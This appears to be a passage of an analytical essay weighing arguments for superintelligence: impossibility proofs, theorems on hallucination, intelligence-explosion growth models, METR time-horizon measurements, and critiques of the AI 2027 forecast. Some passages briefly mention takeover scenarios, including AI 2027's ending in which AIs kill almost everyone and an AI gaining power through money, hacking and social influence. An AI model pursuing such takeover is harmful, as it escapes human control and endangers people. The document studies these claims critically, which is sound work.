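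A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard as Hirahara's. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people do this in practice. Some human behaviour is certainly impossible for a machine to learn. If a spy encrypts messages with a secret random key, for example, nobody can learn to predict them from the messages alone, but that is not an interesting limit on AI. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for learning systems that start with a structure suited to their task, as the networks that first mastered ImageNet did.

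Children are a useful test of this last point, because they learn to behave like humans from fairly little experience. A defender of the theorem would say, correctly, that a child's brain is already suited to the job. But this means the right starting structure can make the problem manageable, and the theorem does not rule out engineers finding one. Guerzhoy does not claim that they will, and he agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. His objection defeats their proof, though some of their doubts about how researchers test AI may still be right.

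The blogger SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, criticizes the same paper on different grounds and thinks the main argument for AI doom repeats its mistake. He says the paper relies on the roughly 10^270 situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. Almost all of those are nonsense that no sensible program would evaluate, and a phone's autocorrect handles a similarly rapid growth in possibilities. This is a fair criticism of how people often use the result, but it doesn't apply to the formal proof, which depends on Hirahara's problem and not on the size of that number.

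Even a sound version of the theorem would not address much of the superintelligence argument, because the theorem is about machines that behave like people, and a superintelligence only needs to outperform people. For instance, AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player without imitating any of them.

Another attempt at an impossibility proof fails in a similar way. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that the human brain and nervous system are too complex for mathematics to model perfectly. Rapaport (2023) replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown this, at most, for today's mathematics, and that an artificial general intelligence may not need a perfect model of a human.

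### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024) offered a proof that no improvement will ever end this. They used a method from Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century work on infinite sets. They list all language models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. They then define a "truth" f so that the correct answer to question s_i differs from every answer given by h₁, h₂, …, h_i. The first model is therefore wrong about every question, the second about every question from s₂ onwards, and so on, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

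The reasoning is valid, but f has no connection with the real world, because the authors built it from the models' own answers to make those answers wrong. The same construction would work against any list of encyclopaedias that answered every question by a fixed rule. The proof shows that no model can be right in every imaginable world, but not how often a model must be wrong about medicine or history in this one. The definition also counts "I don't know" as an error whenever f gives some other answer, although a model that admits ignorance is not hallucinating in the ordinary sense.

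In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a theorem closer to practice, about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once. By a method that I. J. Good developed from Turing's wartime codebreaking, the next birthday drawn from the same source would have about a 20% chance of being new. A model whose probabilities match the data must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all the possibilities are false, so when it produces text according to those probabilities, it will invent a birthday about 20% of the time.

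This limit holds for models that have only learned to imitate text, but not for a model that may look things up or decline to answer. In a later paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two researchers at OpenAI state that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful.

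The later paper attributes much of the problem to how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. Developers could make that change now, but their chatbots would then say "I don't know" more often than users like.

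## Whether AI that improves AI produces an explosion

The gains from scaling have so far depended on people, who invent the training methods and pay for the chips. According to the superintelligence argument, AI will take over much of the inventing. I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in which each machine designs a better one. Whether AI taking over the inventing would set off such an explosion depends largely on how quickly the research gets harder.

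I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out a premise that would support this, namely that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The 25th machine is then more than ten times as intelligent as the people who built the first, and the 73rd more than a thousand times.

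This example assumes that intelligence has a unit, which Pinker and others dispute. It also leaves out time. If each generation took two years, the thousandfold gain would take almost 150 years, too slow to count as an explosion. For an explosion, the generations would have to get shorter or each one would have to bring a larger gain, and researchers have recently studied when that would happen.

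### The growth equation

Economists partly avoid the problem of units by studying software efficiency (A). When A doubles, developers can train a model to a given standard with half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

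The usual model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1.

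The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the number of AI systems doing research, and so on. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

The pace of growth depends heavily on λ. Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the last, so ten doublings take just under three years. The doubling times add up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the first, so infinitely many doublings fit into a little under four years. At λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long as the last, so ten doublings take about 15 years.

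A λ above 1 makes the arithmetic easier, but it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Economists generally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts. An r of 1.2 is still possible if ideas become harder to find at a slower rate. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first one. So r determines whether growth accelerates, and λ − β determines how sharply.

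No real process could follow the accelerating case to its end. In the λ = 1.2 example, the 41st doubling would take about 17 hours, much less time than a company needs to train a large model. By then, software would be a trillion times as efficient as it was at the start. But every useful calculation needs some minimum number of steps, and as researchers approached that minimum, r would fall below 1 and growth would slow. A similar equation once fitted world population very well, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used it to project an infinite population by 2026. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion. The serious claim is therefore that growth could accelerate for a while, and the dispute is over how far it would get before it slowed.

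### Thorstad's doubts about the growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim, made by defenders of the hypothesis, that machines would then keep improving until they were smarter than people by roughly as much as people are smarter than mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he finds the evidence weak.

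Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI systems doing research would handle large amounts of background knowledge better than people do, but Thorstad argues that good ideas would become harder for them to find too.

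Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt an explosion. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The factories that make them cost billions of dollars. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

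The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because whether a program's progress counts as slow depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially.

The record of computer chips, one of Thorstad's main examples of ideas getting harder to find, also supports him less than it seems to. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, for a little over 21 doublings in total. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. The number of transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so by this measure r was about 5. Ideas got much harder to find, but r stayed far above 1. An r above 1 leads to acceleration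 only once the product does the research. Chip-making never exploded, because people did the research and the number of engineers did not double whenever the number of transistors did.

Other fields look very different. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who compiled the figures on chips, also studied the whole US economy, and their results imply an r of about a third. The pond argument shows that β is above zero, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts, but not whether β is larger than λ.

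Thorstad is more convincing about the arguments that philosophers have offered for an explosion. Chalmers supports his premise with one example, in which Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important, though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad replies that a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would last. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

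Nick Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. He defines the rate of progress as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. To get an explosion, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he supports this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But effort had risen 18-fold, so the chips had become harder to improve.

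So neither the older arguments for an explosion nor the general reasons against one settle whether it would happen. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This matters because a system might become dangerous well before it surpassed people by as much as people surpass mice. He answers that anyone who predicts catastrophe without an explosion has more to prove. If AI improves slowly, people have time to react and rival systems have time to compete, so defenders would have to explain how an AI could still take over with ordinary advantages such as money, hacking skill and social influence. This objection weakens the near-certain version of the superintelligence argument more than the moderate one.

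### Estimates of r

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has done much of the work on whether r for AI software is above 1. In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued there that it probably is, and that a software explosion on existing chips was therefore a real possibility. They drew partly on estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues of the returns to research in several areas of software. The historical evidence in those areas is imperfect and mixed, and an estimate for a chess program or an image classifier may not apply to language models.

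Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a median estimate of 1.2 for r at the moment when AI fully automates AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow quickly at the low end and accelerate very sharply at the high end. They ran a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and let r fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time.

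They had to guess how far software could improve before reaching those limits, so they asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain it could become, and then asked others to review the answers. In the comments on the paper, one author called the resulting estimates "especially speculative". He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the simulation, and that this should put more probability on very dramatic explosions. Wider uncertainty also leaves more room for a fizzle. The estimates make an explosion plausible enough to take seriously, but the figures of 60% and 20% are organised guesses rather than measurements.

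### Experiments and the chips to run them

The equation with R proportional to A assumes that research needs only researchers. In practice they also have to test their ideas, and tests take time. The Pfizer scientist Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a ceiling on how much intelligence can help with this. Suppose a researcher picks a productive idea with probability b and otherwise chooses at random from a pool in which a fraction p of the ideas are productive. The chance of testing a productive idea is then

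b + (1 − b)p.

If b is 0.9 for an AI and 0.1 for a human, and half the ideas are productive, the AI makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as a human. Its advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but can never exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took 100.

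The ceiling follows from the assumption that intelligence affects only which idea to test. A better researcher might also design a cheaper test or learn more from each result. Luuk also says his argument is weaker in purely digital fields, where trial and error can be very fast. AI research is largely digital, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or build a prototype, but a serious experiment can still occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

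Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of computing power and one unit of labour, weighted equally. If σ is 2, increasing labour alone 100-fold raises effective research effort about 30-fold, and adding more labour keeps raising it. If σ is 0.5, research effort never doubles, however many researchers the laboratory adds.

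When σ is above 1, the usual condition for an explosion applies, which is that r is above 1. When σ is below 1, the chips limit effective research effort, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. If β were negative, human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they looked at how AI companies responded when computing power became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should shift strongly towards chips. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When they measured computing power directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, so an explosion looked possible. But larger models require larger experiments, so they also counted how many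 experiments near the size of the best current models a company could run. With that measure, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If that is right, experiments used about nine times as much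 computing as final training, rather than a third as much, in the one company and year for which Whitfill and Wu had a report.

AI researchers may need fewer experiments near the size of the best models if they become good at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. But chips may also matter in another way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been much faster for large models than for small ones, so better algorithms might be of little use until a developer has more chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this difference may have arisen because researchers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that suit large models. With a fixed supply, they might have found different methods.

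The supply of chips and data need not stay fixed for long either, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of both. This loop is slower because factories, power stations and data centres take time to build and can meet local opposition. Such opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Human labour could also be a bottleneck. If people had to do a tenth of the research tasks, they would limit the speed-up to about tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. If better AI cut their share to a twentieth, the limit would rise to about twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both increasing how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. An explosion could then depend on both how quickly that share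 disappears and how efficient AI labour becomes. The model leaves out bottlenecks in computing power for experiments, so it does not settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu studied.

### How much AI research AI already does

By 2026 AI was contributing to AI research, though most figures on how much it contributed come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic's researchers estimated in the spring that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that each engineer was adding roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

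These numbers are hard to interpret. Producing eight times as much code does not mean making eight times as much progress, especially if the code is longer than it needs to be. A 100-fold rise could take a share from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and OpenAI has not published the starting point. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a good reason to discount self-assessments. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

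The broader measures also conflict. Anthropic rates how much of its AI research Claude leads, and this automation index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research speed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Both findings are compatible with the rise in the index if AI has taken over work that was never the main obstacle, or if people spend much of the time they save checking its output.

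Other researchers think the trend matters more than the present level. A September paper by Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others gives tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. That would be a large change, but automating such projects does not by itself make r greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most useful attempt to connect such evidence to the growth equation. They ask whether progress could already accelerate without more people or chips. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the main research inputs, so they estimate r at about 1. They then measure how much efficiency gains improve a model, and find that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With r at 1, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort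 for the loop to sustain itself, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

They then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If Anthropic's researchers did become four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. Doubling software efficiency would then have increased research effort by about half. That feedback is substantial but too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

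The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of training, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple, r becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the fourfold gain would be enough. METR's lower figures, a gain of 1.4 to 2 times over the same 16 points, would fall short at only 2% to 4% per point. Even the fourfold figure probably overstates the growth in research effort, because it measures only what people get done, and research also requires chips.

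An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 19% per point, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. On the best reading of the evidence, the loop was probably not self-sustaining by September 2026 but was getting stronger, and nobody outside the companies could measure it well.

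*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, as the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which progress gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. Progress can be very fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies keep buying chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. So neither the rapid gains of the past two years nor the lack of a visible jump is enough to establish whether an explosion has begun.

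More informative data would be fairly easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. They also propose a randomised trial to measure what a more capable model adds to research. The companies already hold most of the spending data, but they have commercial reasons to keep it private.

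### A short burst, or an acceleration in only some skills

Even a self-sustaining loop could stop early. AI research has many parts, and AI is likely to speed up some more than others. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's share to almost nothing, the total only halves. Further progress then depends on the other process. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity can improve at most twofold, whereas researchers have improved other algorithms by factors of thousands. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for these reasons.

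They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. AI improves fastest on tasks where a program can score the result, so an acceleration might bring striking results in software and mathematics while progress in medicine or management remained slow. The acceleration could still spread if, for example, a narrow system discovered how to make models learn new skills from very few examples.

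A narrow acceleration would be much smaller than the explosion Good described, but it could still be dangerous. AI systems could get better at hacking as their algorithms improved, and developers would have less time to test each new system before the next one arrived.

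## Forecasts that put a date on superintelligence

Forecasters have put dates on superintelligence, although nobody outside the AI companies can yet measure well whether AI is accelerating its own development. Many of their forecasts extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The best-known example is the scenario *AI 2027*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking the right kind of file from a list of four, takes a person about 3 seconds. Another, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the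 average time of successful attempts as a task's length. Each AI agent tried every task about eight times.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the agent completes 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they can complete.

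In the original results, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and gave new estimates:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
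| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The horizon's doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows less than 4-fold each year, and at the last, about 17-fold. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

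In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite", so the series can no longer show how fast the best models are improving.

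### Tidy tasks and missing measurements

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they come with clear instructions and a program can score the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is fairly good evidence that the trend extends beyond the tidiest tasks. As METR itself says, it doesn't mean that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do an employee's day of work. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

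The people whose working times set the task lengths also lacked an employee's knowledge of the project. On a small set of problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. If the same ratios held elsewhere, someone who knew the project well might finish that task in 7 to 24 minutes.

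The longest horizons are also based on little measured data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

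The fitted curve can also give odd results. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, which flattened its curve and moved the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

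These problems make any single figure doubtful, but they matter less for a trend over several years. If a figure is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast shifts by one doubling time, which METR has measured at three to seven months.

Others object to the 50% standard because few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that a model could do at 80% reliability what its predecessors had done at 50% about 14 months earlier. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar that it expects higher reliability levels to follow the same pattern. If the gap stays the same, demanding more reliability only delays the forecast. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were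 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% ones, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 10. The failures on easy tasks may explain much of that increase, so it is too early to say that reliability is falling behind.

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. They expected AI to reach that point between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or possibly in 2027 if the faster recent pace continued. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that this pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A month-long horizon on software tasks would still be well short of superintelligence, so putting a date on superintelligence requires further assumptions.

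### The curve behind AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, China steals its model, and within about a year AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass people. In the ending that Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered more likely, the race continues and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and people keep control.

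A model published alongside the story estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes in 2025 to the length each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. The first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a steady doubling time and roughly 40% to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

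In the shrinking case, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever it was at the start. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, drew attention to this. The critic, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, noted that even a starting horizon of a nanosecond would give a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The table counts a month as 167 working hours:

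| Start and target | Doublings get 10% shorter | Steady doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to six weeks | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes to ten years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to six weeks | 45 months | 206 months |

With the shrinking doubling time, starting 60 billion times lower delays the forecast date by only about 15 months. That assumption was a large part of the forecast, but the forecast also gave weight to steady doublings, so the starting value had more effect on the overall result. When a Reddit user ran the forecast's program with a start of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

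The available data could not show which curve was right. After one year, the curve with a shrinking doubling time gives a time horizon of 115 minutes, and the one with a steady doubling time gives 95 minutes. That gap is far smaller than the factor of two between METR's reasonable ways of fitting a curve to Opus 4.6 at the 80% level. After three years, the first curve gives almost 10,000 hours and the second gives 64 hours. titotal made the same point by fitting two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

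The forecast therefore depended on the 10%, and the authors had little evidence for it. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months at 5%, but after 30 months at 15%, the figure in the caption of a graph they had circulated. Yet the program used exactly 10% in every accelerating run. It drew most other quantities at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen, ran many times, and produced a smooth distribution of dates. The simulation shows what the forecasters' guesses imply, and more runs cannot make those guesses more accurate, though a reader could easily mistake the smooth curve for a measurement.

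The forecasters' preferred method had a similar problem. They said they fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but their program used dates they had set themselves. Both methods also included a speed-up from AI doing AI research, so even the "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially. Run backwards, the speed-up calculation implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up work on algorithms by 3% to 30%.

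### What the authors corrected and what they kept

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of their model, and they withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. A fuller reply in December 2025, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, shows how fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and making a few smaller improvements changed the forecast. With Lifland's settings, the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the change in the median.

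The authors still think that doublings will get faster, and now say they should have put the probability of this above Lifland's original 45%. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would beat them at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling can never produce. They also argue that long tasks rely on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that could manage a thousand-year project would need little extra skill to manage a two-thousand-year one.

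The second argument is plausible for very long tasks, but it has little bearing on the step from one hour to one week, which matters more for a forecast of 2027. The first has a gap that the original write-up acknowledges. METR scores success against a fixed standard, not against human performance, so an AI could beat people at every length and still fail more often as tasks got longer. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that doesn't establish the date or the 10%. METR reported that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

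The AI 2027 team also defends publishing an imperfect model, because people have to act on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is assuming something about when AI might do a lawyer's work. Titotal prefers plans that would still work if their assumptions about AI were badly wrong, and the team also supports such plans. *The practical value of flawed models* likewise accepts the objections to the curve but defends using such models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the criticism but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

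A rough model is useful when readers can see which assumptions produce the answer. The authors published their code and invited criticism, so an outsider could find the errors within weeks. But few readers of the story would have looked at the code.

The model also influenced the story's date less than publishing them together suggested. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. His median had moved somewhat later by publication, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The team built the timelines model late in the project, when changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work, mainly to explain their reasoning. Disproving the model therefore removes a published argument for 2027, but the judgement behind that date came before the model.

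A new model released at the end of December 2025 put Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program, in late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, moved that median to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. One reason was new data from METR. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, where both had previously used 5.5 months.

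### How the forecasts have fared

Early in 2026 the authors graded the story's predictions for 2025 and found that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, while the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The superhuman coder in the story arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would arrive around March 2028. The authors were grading their own predictions, though the result did not especially favor them, and progress varied widely between measures.

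This is a respectable record for a detailed forecast in a fast-moving field, but it does not show that the original model is sound. Forecasters can reach a good date through judgement and then support it with a bad calculation. A miss would also be weaker evidence against a forecast than critics might expect. Suppose one model gives a superhuman coder a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%. If none arrives, the odds in favour of the first model only halve, because it gave that outcome a 45% chance and the second gave it 90%. If one does arrive, the odds rise 5.5-fold. Neither result would justify the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time.

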